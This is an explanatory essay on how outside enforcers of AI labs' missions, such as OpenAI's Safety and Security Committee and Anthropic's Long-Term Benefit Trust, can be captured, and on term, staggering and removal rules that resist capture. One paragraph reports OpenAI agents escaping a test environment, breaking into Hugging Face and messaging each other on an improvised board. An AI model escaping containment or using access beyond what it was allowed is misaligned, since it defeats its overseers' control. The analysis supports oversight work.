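# Design features that protect the overseers of an AI lab's mission from capture

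## Who enforces an AI lab's mission, and how can they be captured?

Some companies that build advanced AI have committed to a public mission and given people outside their management some power to enforce it. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Following such a mission can cost a lab money. It may have to hold back a model that customers would pay for, and managers under pressure from investors and competitors are badly placed to insist on the delay.

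A *mission enforcer*, or enforcer, is a person or body outside a lab's management with the power to hold the lab to its stated mission. An enforcer is *captured* when it serves the lab's interests instead of the mission. This can happen without bribery or bad faith. An enforcer who hears only management's account of events, and who would lose a pleasant post by objecting, can end up approving everything while believing each approval was reasonable.

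Rules can make capture harder. *Insulation* is any rule that reduces what the lab can give to, or take from, an enforcer. Examples are a fixed term of office, staggered terms (which end on different dates, so nobody can replace the whole body at once), for-cause removal (dismissal only on listed grounds such as neglect or misconduct, never for disagreement), and a budget and staff that the lab does not control. Other rules add *accountability*, which means that someone else can question the enforcer, reverse its decisions or replace it. Duties to give reasons, public reports and overlapping enforcers mostly work this way. Insulation becomes *entrenchment* when it is so strong that nobody can correct or replace an enforcer, even one that fails. An entrenched enforcer that can pursue its own interests or persist in its errors unchecked is an *unaccountable guardian*.

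### The present enforcers

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit with a stated public purpose. The public cannot elect, remove or sue those directors, as Anthropic acknowledged in describing its own governance. A PBC's mission therefore depends on the directors' goodwill unless somebody else can enforce it.

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), and each has added a body to enforce its mission. OpenAI's is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that started the business. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. A committee of the Foundation's board, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), oversees how the company develops and releases models. OpenAI set out the committee's powers in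 a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), who in return did not object to the company's restructuring. The SSC has an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, and it can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.

Anthropic's enforcer is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects and removes a majority of the company's directors. Embedded assessors, a newer kind of enforcer, are outside evaluators who work inside a lab under an agreement with it and have access to its internal systems. State attorneys general get their enforcement role from charity law. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, whom the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes as "all of humanity" in OpenAI's case.

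### Independence without power, and power without independence

Independence, which is freedom from the lab's influence, is easily confused with power, the ability to change what the lab does. An embedded assessor might take no money from the lab, want no job there, and still have no means of stopping a release. The SSC can stop a release, but for its first year under the memorandum, nearly all its members also sat on the board of the company they were overseeing.

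An enforcer also needs *actual independence*, which shows in its conduct, as well as the *formal independence* that the rules provide. Evidence about the SSC's conduct is limited. Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon machine-learning professor who chairs it, testified in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive Sam Altman. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, that its requests for more data had held up others, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of legal advocates critical of the restructuring, called this encouraging but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee intervened. The testimony shows that a committee with close ties to the company can act. It is much less clear how the committee would behave when a delay is very expensive, since the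 requests that met no resistance may not have cost the company much.

### Seven channels of capture

Selection is the first risk, because a lab that picks an agreeable enforcer doesn't need to pressure one later. Anthropic's board chose the first five LTBT trustees itself, after a search of about a year. Trustees elect their successors, so the company's direct influence fades, though the first trustees' outlook may persist. OpenAI began from a weaker position, because Altman was already on the SSC when the company announced that Kolter would join, although the committee exists largely to check Altman. He has since stepped down from the committee, which Tyler Whitmer, one of Not For Private Gain's lawyers, welcomed in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview about the restructuring. The memorandum leaves another opening for capture, because it requires a majority of the company's directors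 to be independent but lets the company's own board decide who qualifies.

An enforcer who wants another term has a reason to please whoever grants it, and short terms make renewal come up sooner. Trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) serve one-year terms, but their fellow trustees, not the company, vote on renewal.

Overseers can lose their seats without anyone using a formal power to remove them. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board used its strongest power over management when it fired Altman, but it then brought him back. Two independent directors resigned after his return, within days of the firing, and Adam D'Angelo is the only member of that board who still holds a seat, according to Inside Philanthropy.

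Overseers can be captured through financial interests other than fees. Anthropic requires that its trustees have no financial interest in the company, which closes the most direct route. But many of the people qualified to oversee an AI lab run businesses that trade with one, so the lab can affect their wealth without paying them anything. A state can also lose economically if a lab leaves. The opening clauses of the California memorandum credit OpenAI with thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars of economic impact in the state, and its first commitment keeps the headquarters there. Whitmer mentioned press speculation that an implied threat to leave had put pressure on California officials, but this is second-hand, and he offered it only as one of several pressures.

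Information is perhaps the channel of influence a lab controls most completely, because enforcers can object only to what they hear about. Natasha McCauley, an OpenAI director from 2018 to 2023, testified in the Musk trial that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", as Piedmont Exedra reported. She had voted to fire Altman, so her account should be discounted somewhat, but part-time directors depend on management for information whatever they think of the CEO. The California memorandum now entitles the SSC's chair to everything the company's board regularly receives, plus anything else the board receives on safety and security, but management also decides what the board receives.

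In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Staff had noticed agents exchanging messages on an improvised board as early as May. On June 27, responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. Not For Private Gain could not determine whether anyone had told OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) about the earlier failures.

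The hope of a later job can influence enforcers. Fidji Simo left OpenAI's board to run the company's applications business. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, said everyone suspects the job is very highly paid. Nobody has shown that the prospect of it affected her work as a director, but the remaining directors can see that such a move is possible.

Social ties are the hardest channel of capture to write a rule against. The field is small, as Paul Christiano's career illustrates. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He was one of the LTBT's first trustees, worked on model evaluation for the US government, and now sits on OpenAI's SSC. People who have worked together and expect to meet again find it unpleasant to accuse one another of recklessness. They also tend to share assumptions, which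 can't be detected with a conflict-of-interest form.

### OpenAI's two boards

Most of these channels are present in the relationship between the Foundation's board and the company's. After the restructuring of October 2025, the Foundation had eight directors, seven of whom also sat on the board of OpenAI Group PBC. The eighth, Kolter, could attend the company's meetings but not vote. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026), an Associated Press article, described the same overlap three months later. The Foundation's strongest sanction is to dismiss the company's directors, but almost all of them are also its own directors.

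OpenAI says that shared directors keep its mission, long-term incentives and commercial success aligned and "avoid fragmented governance". Whitmer, though a critic, gave a fair account of the argument for overlap. Overlapping boards are common in corporate families and reduce friction, because a director who decides for the nonprofit to delay a model also sits on the board of the company that must carry out the delay. Dual directors also see the company's papers without having to ask.

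He objects that the arrangement then depends on the character of a few people, who must remember at each vote which of two sets of duties they are fulfilling. He would have preferred roughly the reverse, with about two shared directors and the rest separate.

The company's charter narrows the legal conflict for dual directors. On safety and security issues, it requires the company's directors to consider only the mission and ignore stockholders' financial interests, so a dual director has a single legal duty on those issues. The effect of this rule depends largely on what counts as a safety and security issue, and OpenAI has not published its interpretation of the phrase. The rule is also hard for outsiders to police, because it governs how directors reason and does not change their other interests.

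Both attorneys general wanted more separation. California's memorandum required that, within a year, at least one current nonprofit director besides the SSC's chair serve only on the nonprofit's board. In its version, Delaware asked for at least two nonprofit-only directors, including the chair. OpenAI said a second director would "transition" to the Foundation alone, which suggests that someone already on both boards would give up their seat on the company's board.

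That did not happen. In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. On September 9, seven weeks before the deadline, Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC, but he is only a non-voting observer at the company. The advocacy page *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that his appointment satisfied the memorandum but dismisses it as the bare minimum. The critics have a point, since nonprofit-only directors went from one of eight to two of eleven, while the number of directors on both boards rose from seven to nine. The change is larger on the SSC, which can stop a release. When Whitmer described the committee, Kolter was the only one of its four members who was not on the company's board. If nobody else has joined or left, two of its five members are now outside that board.

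The OpenAI Foundation explained the choice by saying that governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Christiano (2026) gave some support for this the same day in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. A captured enforcer would be unlikely to write this, but it was his first day, and most ways of capturing an enforcer take time.

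Commenters on the LessWrong forum copy of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* were divided on this. One argued that affiliation with OpenAI had historically led safety researchers, including Christiano and the commenter, to behave with less integrity, and that AI companies had captured much of the safety field. Another thought it reasonable for some thoughtful people to join powerful institutions and give up part of their public voice while others stay outside. When asked, Christiano confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement when he left in 2021, which included a promise not to disparage the company, and that he holds no OpenAI equity. These opinions and personal disclosures cannot settle how he will vote, but they suggest watching whether he continues to criticize OpenAI in public when he thinks it deserves it.

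The two directors who joined in July face a different complaint, that their companies are OpenAI customers. Vélez is the founder and chief executive of the digital bank Nubank, and Vince runs BNY, an American financial services company. Both firms are large enough customers that OpenAI profiles them on its website, and Not For Private Gain argues that this may create conflicts of interest. The OpenAI Foundation presented the two men as leaders who combine innovation with disciplined governance, and Vince was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs. Being a customer is also a weaker tie than owning shares, since a bank can buy its AI elsewhere. The lab can still offer or withhold early access, good terms and attention, but how much influence that gives it depends on how hard it would be for the customer to switch.

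D'Angelo, who sits on the SSC, also runs Quora, whose product Poe resells OpenAI's models. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, heads Sierra, a startup that depends on models from OpenAI and other developers. *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he’ll recuse himself* (Robison, 2024) reports that Taylor plans to step aside wherever the two businesses might overlap. Recusal is the ordinary corporate remedy, and it works for a contract between OpenAI and Sierra, but it is poorly suited to safety oversight. A decision to halt a major model affects every business built on OpenAI's products, so directors who recused themselves from all such decisions would be giving up much of their job.

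### A condition for capture

A simple inequality brings the channels together. An enforcer yields to the lab when

$$B > pL + c$$

where $B$ is the value to the enforcer of everything the lab can offer or withhold, $p$ is the chance that somebody exposes the yielding, $L$ is what the enforcer would lose on exposure, and $c$ is the personal cost of yielding, such as shame or the breach of a sincere conviction. Take some invented numbers. The lab's goodwill is worth 100 to a director, exposure would cost 400, the chance of it is one in ten, and yielding would cost 30 in self-respect. The right-hand side comes to 70, and the director yields. Double the chance of exposure and it comes to 110, and the director holds firm. A rule that cut the lab's offer from 100 to 60 would have done just as well.

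The condition simplifies a model from the economist Jean Tirole's 1986 paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, in which an owner employs a supervisor to find out how productive a worker is. The supervisor sometimes finds proof and sometimes finds nothing, and can hide proof but not forge it. When the worker gains from the owner's ignorance, the worker will pay the supervisor to report finding nothing. The owner can prevent this by rewarding an honest report with at least as much as the worker would pay for silence. The inequality above replaces that reward with an expected loss from exposure, which suits trustees and directors better because nobody pays them for halting a model.

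In Tirole's model, a worker will never pay a supervisor more for silence than the silence is worth to the worker, so the worker's stake caps the bribe. The same limit applies directly to an AI lab, but avoiding months of delay to a leading model may be worth a great deal to the lab. Penalties on an individual can hardly be made large enough to match that, which is a reason to want rules that stop the lab's offer from reaching the enforcer at all.

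| Safeguard | Term it changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and staggered terms | Lowers $B$ | The lab has no renewal to offer, and nobody can replace the whole body at once |
| Removal protections | Lower $B$ | The lab cannot threaten the enforcer's seat over a disagreement |
| Independent money and staff | Lower $B$ | The lab cannot cut the budget or withdraw the people who do the work |
| Duty to give reasons | Raises $p$ and $c$ | Outsiders can test the stated reasons, and the enforcer must sign them |
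| Public reporting | Raises $p$ and $L$ | More people can notice a surrender, and the enforcer's reputation is at stake |
| Several overlapping enforcers | Raises $p$ | A second enforcer may catch what the first let pass, and the lab must win over both |

The terms are not independent. Removal protection lowers $B$, but it can also lower $L$, because an enforcer who cannot lose the post has less to fear from exposure. With enough protection, the right-hand side shrinks along with the left, which represents entrenchment.

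The inequality also treats yielding as a choice, but some overseers are captured without making one. A director whom the lab selected for sharing its outlook already agrees with it, and a committee that never hears of an incident cannot decide how to respond. Social ties fit the inequality only partly. They lower $c$ because going along with respected colleagues does not feel like betrayal.

### Where the safeguards come from

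Much of this list comes from *Insulating Agencies* (2010), a paper about government regulators by the American legal scholar Rachel Barkow. Lawyers had long judged an agency's independence mainly by whether the president could dismiss its head. Barkow argued that well-organized industries can capture an agency even when the president can't do this, and that less conspicuous features deserve as much attention: where the agency's money comes from, who may serve and where they may work afterwards, whether other agencies or the states can enforce the same law, and whether the agency can gather and publish information that helps it in political fights. The duty to give reasons comes from administrative law more generally.

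Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier asked similar questions about AI companies in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023). They considered what such a board should be responsible for, what legal form it should take, who should sit on it, how it should make decisions, whether those decisions should be binding, and what resources it would need. The paper is now dated, since it appeared months before OpenAI's board fired Altman and long before the SSC acquired its present powers, but a lab still has to make the same choices.

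One serious limit on applying Barkow's work to AI labs is that the labs have largely drafted the rules for their own enforcers. A legislature creates an agency, and the regulated firms can only lobby over its design. Anthropic designed the LTBT with its own advisers and allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, and kept that oversight only after two state attorneys general intervened.

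## How long should an enforcer serve, and should terms be staggered?

A lab that writes the rules for its own enforcer has to decide how long a term lasts, whether the same person can serve another, and whether the seats expire together or on different dates. A lab can set each of these separately, though people tend to discuss them as one because all three affect how secure an enforcer feels. For example, five trustees might have ten-year terms that all end on the same day, or one-year terms that someone renews for decades.

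Renewal is the lab's easiest way to influence a trustee. Suppose the lab's board decides whether a trustee gets a second term, and the trustee values that term at 60 on the same kind of invented scale as before. If a difficult vote would cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 40%, casting it would lower the term's expected value to the trustee by half of 60, or 30. That amount becomes part of $B$, the value of everything the lab can offer or withhold. The board doesn't have to make a threat for this to affect the vote, because the trustee already knows that the board decides on renewal.

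If someone other than the lab decides whether to renew an enforcer's term, they gain the power over the enforcer that the lab would have had. In *Are Appointed Judges Strategic Too?* (2009), the legal scholar Joanna Shepherd examined state supreme court decisions from 1995 to 1998 and found that judges who depended on a governor or legislature for reappointment were more likely to vote for litigants from that branch of government. States that reappoint judges this way differ from other states in many respects, so the reappointment method may not explain the result, but it is roughly what one would expect if judges consider the wishes of whoever controls their next term.

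If enforcers can serve only one term, nobody can influence them by offering reappointment. Judges of the European Court of Human Rights used to serve six-year terms and could stand for re-election, but since 2010 they have served a single nine-year term. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve a single eight-year term, and the head of the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, serves a single fifteen-year term.

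Single terms have to be fairly long to work. An enforcer who must leave after two years has barely learned the job before looking for another, possibly with the lab or its business partners. A longer term only postpones that problem, and it lets a bad appointment last for years unless someone can dismiss the enforcer.

### The arithmetic of staggering

Take a body of $n$ seats with terms of $T$ years and evenly spaced expiry dates. One seat opens every $T/n$ years. Now suppose that a hostile appointer, someone who wants to turn the body around, gains the power to fill seats as they open. The first seat opens at some point within the next $T/n$ years. If the appointer needs $m$ seats for a majority, the other $m-1$ follow at intervals of $T/n$, so the time needed to fill a majority lies between

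$$(m-1)\frac{T}{n} \quad \text{and} \quad m\frac{T}{n}.$$

| Body | A seat opens every | Seats for a majority | Time to a majority, staggered | Time if all terms ended together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five seats, five-year terms | 1 year | 3 | 2 to 3 years | 0 to 5 years |
| Five seats, one-year terms | 2.4 months | 3 | 4.8 to 7.2 months | 0 to 12 months |
| US Federal Reserve Board: seven seats, fourteen-year terms | 2 years | 4 | 6 to 8 years | 0 to 14 years |

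The last two columns have the same midpoint in every row. This is true of any body with an odd number of seats, because the midpoint of the staggered range is $(m-\tfrac{1}{2})T/n$, which equals $T/2$ when $m=(n+1)/2$. Staggering therefore narrows the range of waits for a majority without lengthening the average. This rules out the case where a hostile appointer arrives the week before every seat expires. That protection is useful, especially against someone who can choose when to act. But only longer terms raise the average, and a hostile appointer could still take over a body with five staggered one-year terms within about seven months.

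The formula also holds only if everyone serves a full term, which members of the Federal Reserve Board, the governing body of the US central bank, rarely do. If they did, a president would need six to eight years to fill four of its seven seats. Barack Obama's own appointees held a majority by May 2012, three years and four months after he took office. Donald Trump's did in December 2020, just under four years into his first term, and Joe Biden's in September 2023, after two years and eight months. The presidents reached these majorities without dismissing any members, because some members resigned early and each president inherited at least one empty seat.

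The formula therefore works better with average service than with the official term. If governors left after an average of seven years, a seat would open every year, and the range would fall to three to four years, which is close to what happened. Members of an AI lab's enforcer could easily leave even sooner, because people qualified for the role receive many other offers.

Early departures can also bring back renewal. A Fed governor who has served a full fourteen-year term cannot be reappointed, but one who joins partway through a predecessor's term can then receive a full term. Jerome Powell joined in May 2012 to finish a term that ended in January 2014, so he needed a president's favor again in less than two years to stay on. A designer could prevent this by making the first appointment final, however short. Some members would then serve very short terms, unless each newcomer got a full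 term, in which case the terms would gradually lose their even spacing.

### Long service makes collusion easier

The main argument against long terms is that the lab and the enforcer get used to each other. Tirole's model of supervision, which lies behind the inequality for $B$, assumes that a supervisor and a worker can strike a corrupt bargain and will both keep to it, even though no court would enforce it. *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (1999), by the economist David Martimort, instead models a regulator and an industry that can rely only on the prospect of dealing with each other again. In his model, collusion becomes easier as the relationship goes on, so the legislature does best to give an ageing agency less discretion and more rules, which makes it more bureaucratic. Martimort formalized a pattern that political scientists had described decades earlier, in which regulators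 often start out vigorous and end up close to the industry they regulate.

A much simpler calculation than his gives the basic idea. Each year the enforcer makes a decision worth $v$ to the lab, and the lab later returns a favor that costs it $r$. By then the lab already has the decision, so it pays up only if it wants more of them. Let $\delta$ be the chance that the two deal with each other again next year, on the same terms. If the lab stops paying, it saves $r$ and loses an expected stream of future gains worth $\delta(v-r)/(1-\delta)$. It keeps its side of the bargain when the stream is worth at least $r$, which simplifies to

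$$r \le \delta v.$$

If the lab and an enforcer have a 90% chance of meeting again, the lab can credibly promise favors worth up to 90% of what each decision is worth to it. The limit falls to half if the chance is 50%, and if the enforcer is certain to leave tomorrow, the lab cannot credibly promise any favors.

This makes the single long term look less attractive. It removes renewal as a possible reward, but it also gives the lab and the enforcer perhaps fourteen years to build up trust. In theory, a known end date should prevent that trust. The lab has no reason to return a favor in the final year, so the enforcer should grant nothing that year, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year. I wouldn't put much weight on this argument, because people seldom reason that far backwards. The lab will also still be there after the enforcer leaves, and it has a reason to repay past favors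 because the next enforcer can see whether the last one got a good job.

Auditors provide some evidence on how much familiarity matters. Companies pay the firms that audit their accounts, and regulators have long worried that the two become too close. The European Union generally makes large listed companies change audit firms after ten years, though member states can allow extensions. The United States requires only that the partner leading the audit step aside after five years. In 2011 its audit regulator considered making companies change firms as well, but it later dropped the idea.

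Research on the effects is mixed. In *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality* (2006), Peter Carey and Roger Simnett studied Australian companies using data from before the country required audit partners to rotate. Long-serving partners were less likely to warn that a struggling client might fail, which fits the worry about familiarity. But they found no link between long service and unusual accounting adjustments, another common sign of poor auditing.

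Changing the whole audit firm has a clearer drawback. Italy has required it for decades, with a limit of nine years. Mara Cameran and colleagues found in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015) that the quality of reported earnings there was lower in a new auditor's first three years than later on. In *Does Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation Enhance Auditor Independence?* (2009), Emiliano Ruiz-Barbadillo and colleagues found no sign that Spain's rotation rule had made auditors more willing to issue warnings. However, Spain repealed the rule after seven years, so its nine-year limit had little time to take effect.

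These studies infer the quality of an audit from the published accounts, which change far less from year to year than AI models do. An enforcer's knowledge of a lab may go out of date faster than an auditor's knowledge of a client, which weakens the case for keeping experienced people. Still, the Italian result counts against very short service. If a fully staffed accounting firm takes about three years to get to know a client, a part-time trustee whose one-year term isn't renewed will spend all of it learning.

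### One-year terms at Anthropic's trust

Trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) serve one-year terms. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust for Anthropic, presented the one-year term as a form of accountability because it makes trustees face frequent re-evaluation by their peers. They listed as a second check the requirement that trustees consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments to the trust and consider their views. When Anthropic announced the newest trustees, it likewise wrote that the existing ones had selected them in consultation with the company.

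Trustees who are not renewed lose little money, since Anthropic says they are paid only for their time and service. They mostly lose influence, access and standing, which may matter a good deal to people who already have successful careers elsewhere.

The trust's membership has changed often. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024 (*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, LessWrong). The next member, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, joined more than a year later. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had joined and that two more of the founding trustees had "concluded their terms". Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July. Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist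 Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

| Date | Change | Trustees afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic names the first five | 5 |
| December 2023 | Jason Matheny leaves | 4 |
| April 2024 | Paul Christiano leaves | 3 |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins | 4 |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins; Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson leave | 3 |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins | 4 |
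| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves for a job at Anthropic | 3 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins | 4 |

Going by these dates, the trust went almost three years without a full five trustees. By October 2026, nine people had served on it and five of them had left. The only founding trustee still there was the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, whose colleagues must have renewed his one-year term more than once.

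Self-renewal helps with the most obvious danger of such short terms. If Anthropic's management controlled renewals, it could refuse to renew a troublesome majority within a year, or within about seven months if the terms were staggered. No outside appointer can do this because the trustees vote on renewals themselves. The company has a right to be consulted but no vote, though a trustee who has annoyed the chief executive may wonder how much weight the company's opinion carries.

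Within the trust, though, very few people control renewal. With three trustees serving, each depends on the other two to stay on. If one trustee thinks the others are too friendly to Anthropic, they can decline to renew that trustee's term within a year and choose the replacement. A trustee who gets along with everyone can stay indefinitely. One-year terms with self-renewal can therefore make dissenters insecure while still allowing the long relationships that make capture easier in Martimort's model. And if a majority were captured, nobody outside the trust could fix the problem by appointing better people as terms ran out.

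Nothing in the public record indicates that this has happened. Bahl and Robinson both praised the company warmly on leaving, and both had served well beyond a single year. But an outsider would find it hard to tell, because a trustee has "concluded" a term whether they declined another or their colleagues refused them one. Longer terms would make a forced exit more visible, because the trustee would have to leave early.

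Cuéllar went from overseeing Anthropic to working for it about seven months after joining the trust, a problem that no rule about term length or renewal could have prevented. His move raises the same worry as Fidji Simo's move from OpenAI's board to its management, although Cuéllar may have received the offer late in his time as a trustee. Banning trustees from taking jobs at the company for some years after they leave the trust would address this directly. The ban would matter more if trustees served single terms, because all of them would eventually have to leave.

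Vacancies also weaken the trust. The trust elects four of the seven directors on Anthropic's board. One of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous LessWrong writer. That left three directors from the trust and three others, two of whom are the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and president. The chief executive normally breaks ties. For more than four months, the trust's directors could not outvote the rest, although nobody had changed any rule or removed anyone. A deadline for filling empty seats would be an easy fix, and so would a rule that departing members stay until a successor arrives, at least when they are not leaving because of a conflict of interest.

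With nonrenewable five-year terms, one ending each year, colleagues could not remove a dissenting trustee before the term ended, and the trust would still get a new member every year. A group that gained control over appointments would need two to three years to fill a majority. Trustees would also serve longer than an auditor's learning period. But Anthropic would lose the yearly review of each trustee and would need another way to remove one who neglected the job.

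### Staggered company boards and the risk of entrenchment

Anthropic filed its share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26, 2026, ahead of a planned stock market listing. Its cover does not mention the trustees' terms, but the prospectus includes a plan to change how long directors serve. At first, the seven co-founders will jointly hold a special share, Class F, with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. Once most of them have left and that share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL.

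Many American companies once had staggered boards, usually as a defense against hostile takeovers, but large companies have mostly gone back to electing every director each year. When only one group of directors is up for election each year, a hostile buyer has to win at two successive annual meetings to gain a majority. The formula gives the same answer if each group counts as a seat. With $n=3$, $m=2$ and $T=3$, a majority takes between one and two years.

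The delay helps companies resist takeovers. Lucian Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian studied hostile bids from 1996 to 2000 in *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (2002). In their data, an effective staggered board raised the average target's chance of staying independent from 34% to 61%. No bidder in the sample overcame such a board by winning elections. In *The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (2005), Bebchuk and Alma Cohen found that companies with staggered boards had lower market values relative to their assets, which they attributed to entrenchment.

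Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe disputed this in *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (2017). Comparing different companies can mislead, because a company that is already doing badly may stagger its board for protection, so they used data going back to 1978 to follow the same companies as they adopted or dropped staggered boards. They found no evidence that adoption was followed by lower value. For companies that relied on innovation or on close relationships with workers, customers and suppliers, adoption was associated with higher value. One interpretation is that a protected board can make long-term commitments that others will believe.

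Their method deals with permanent differences between companies but not fully with timing, since a company might stagger its board just when its prospects are changing. Yakov Amihud, Markus Schmid and Steven Davidoff Solomon reworked the evidence in *Settling the Staggered Board Debate* (2018) and found no significant effect on value in either direction. That seems the safest reading for the average company. Neither side disputes the separate finding that staggering slows down a change of control.

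All of these studies measure value to stockholders, but an enforcer exists partly to accept losses that stockholders would refuse. If a staggered board made Anthropic less profitable, it might be doing its job or just protecting poor directors, and we couldn't tell which from the share price. The innovation result may apply to AI labs, since they do a lot of research, but very few companies in the data had anything like the trust.

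While the trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, ordinary stockholders cannot take control, whether or not directors' terms are staggered. Staggering the terms in three groups would matter more if the trust lost its special stock, or if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired it. According to KSL, the filing provides for both possibilities. In either case, directors committed to the mission would have a year or two before a newcomer could replace most of them at elections.

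The same delay could hinder the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the prospectus, concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left, which is also when the three groups would begin. If the groups include the trust's own directors and the trust came to think they were failing, it would need one to two years to replace most of them as their terms ended. Removing them would be faster, but under Delaware law stockholders can remove the directors of a staggered board only for cause unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Whether the trust had to wait would therefore depend on the wording of its removal power.

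## Who may remove an enforcer, and on what grounds?

A fixed term protects an enforcer only if nobody can end it early. An official may be only partly protected, because a removal rule has several parts. It has to settle who decides, which grounds justify a dismissal, what notice and reasons the enforcer gets, who can review the decision, and what the reviewer can do about a wrongful dismissal.

Each part can fail even if the others work. A lab might have to prove misconduct, but only to its own board. Or a court might find a dismissal unlawful but award only lost pay, which would let the lab remove a trustee by paying the rest of their fees. A lab facing months of delay to a leading model could easily afford that.

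Suppose a lab wants to dismiss an enforcer for opposing a release. The enforcer keeps the seat only if the grounds rule out that dismissal (with probability $g$), a reviewer then takes up the complaint ($r$), and the reviewer restores the enforcer in time to matter ($m$). The chance of keeping the seat is

$$g \times r \times m.$$

If each of the three is 80%, their product is about 51%. An enforcer who values the seat at 100 and is sure the lab would try to remove them still has about 49 at stake, which adds to $B$ in the condition for capture. If any of the three is zero, the product is zero, however high the other two are.

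### Notice without a remedy: the US inspectors general

Inspectors general audit US federal agencies and investigate fraud and waste inside them. The president may remove one without proving fault, but the Inspector General Act requires him to give Congress at least 30 days' notice and substantive reasons specific to the case.

On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the required notice or reasons. Each received the same two-sentence email citing "changing priorities" (AccessWDUN, 2025). The agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Storch v. Hegseth*, the lawsuit that eight of them brought. Senators asked for the notice and reasons but had received no response by the time the court ruled, CBS News reported.

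In that ruling, on September 24, 2025, Judge Ana Reyes concluded that Trump had almost certainly broken the law, but she refused to reinstate anyone. An injunction requires irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not later make good. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quotes her finding that losing 30 days of work did not qualify. If she had reinstated the officials, Trump could have sent Congress the notice and lawfully removed them a month later. She called the missing notice "a statutory violation, not a structural breach" (Government Executive, 2025).

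By then Trump had nominated replacements at five of the agencies, and the Senate had confirmed one. Reyes put off ruling on back pay until the Supreme Court decided a related case. In July 2026, eighteen months after the dismissals, she was still setting a timetable for the two sides to seek a final judgment.

Her reasoning is hard to fault given the statute's terms. The 30 days' notice gives Congress time to object, and Congress did little to object after it lost that notice. A rule that requires notice but lists no grounds for removal protects an enforcer for at most the notice period. An AI lab could satisfy such a rule by giving notice and waiting a month, unless the notice went to someone who could block the dismissal.

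### Staying in office during the dispute

The law lets the president remove governors of the Federal Reserve only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump tried to remove one of them, Lisa Cook, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. She was the first governor to be fired in the central bank's 111 years, according to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026). A district court issued an injunction two weeks later that kept her in the post, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court left it in force by five votes to four.

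According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Supreme Court majority decided that courts may review whether the president has cause to remove a governor. The governor must get notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, possibly only in writing. A court may also order that the governor stay in office while the case is pending, because removing a governor first and compensating them later would interfere with the Fed's independence. The justices did not decide whether Trump could ultimately remove Cook.

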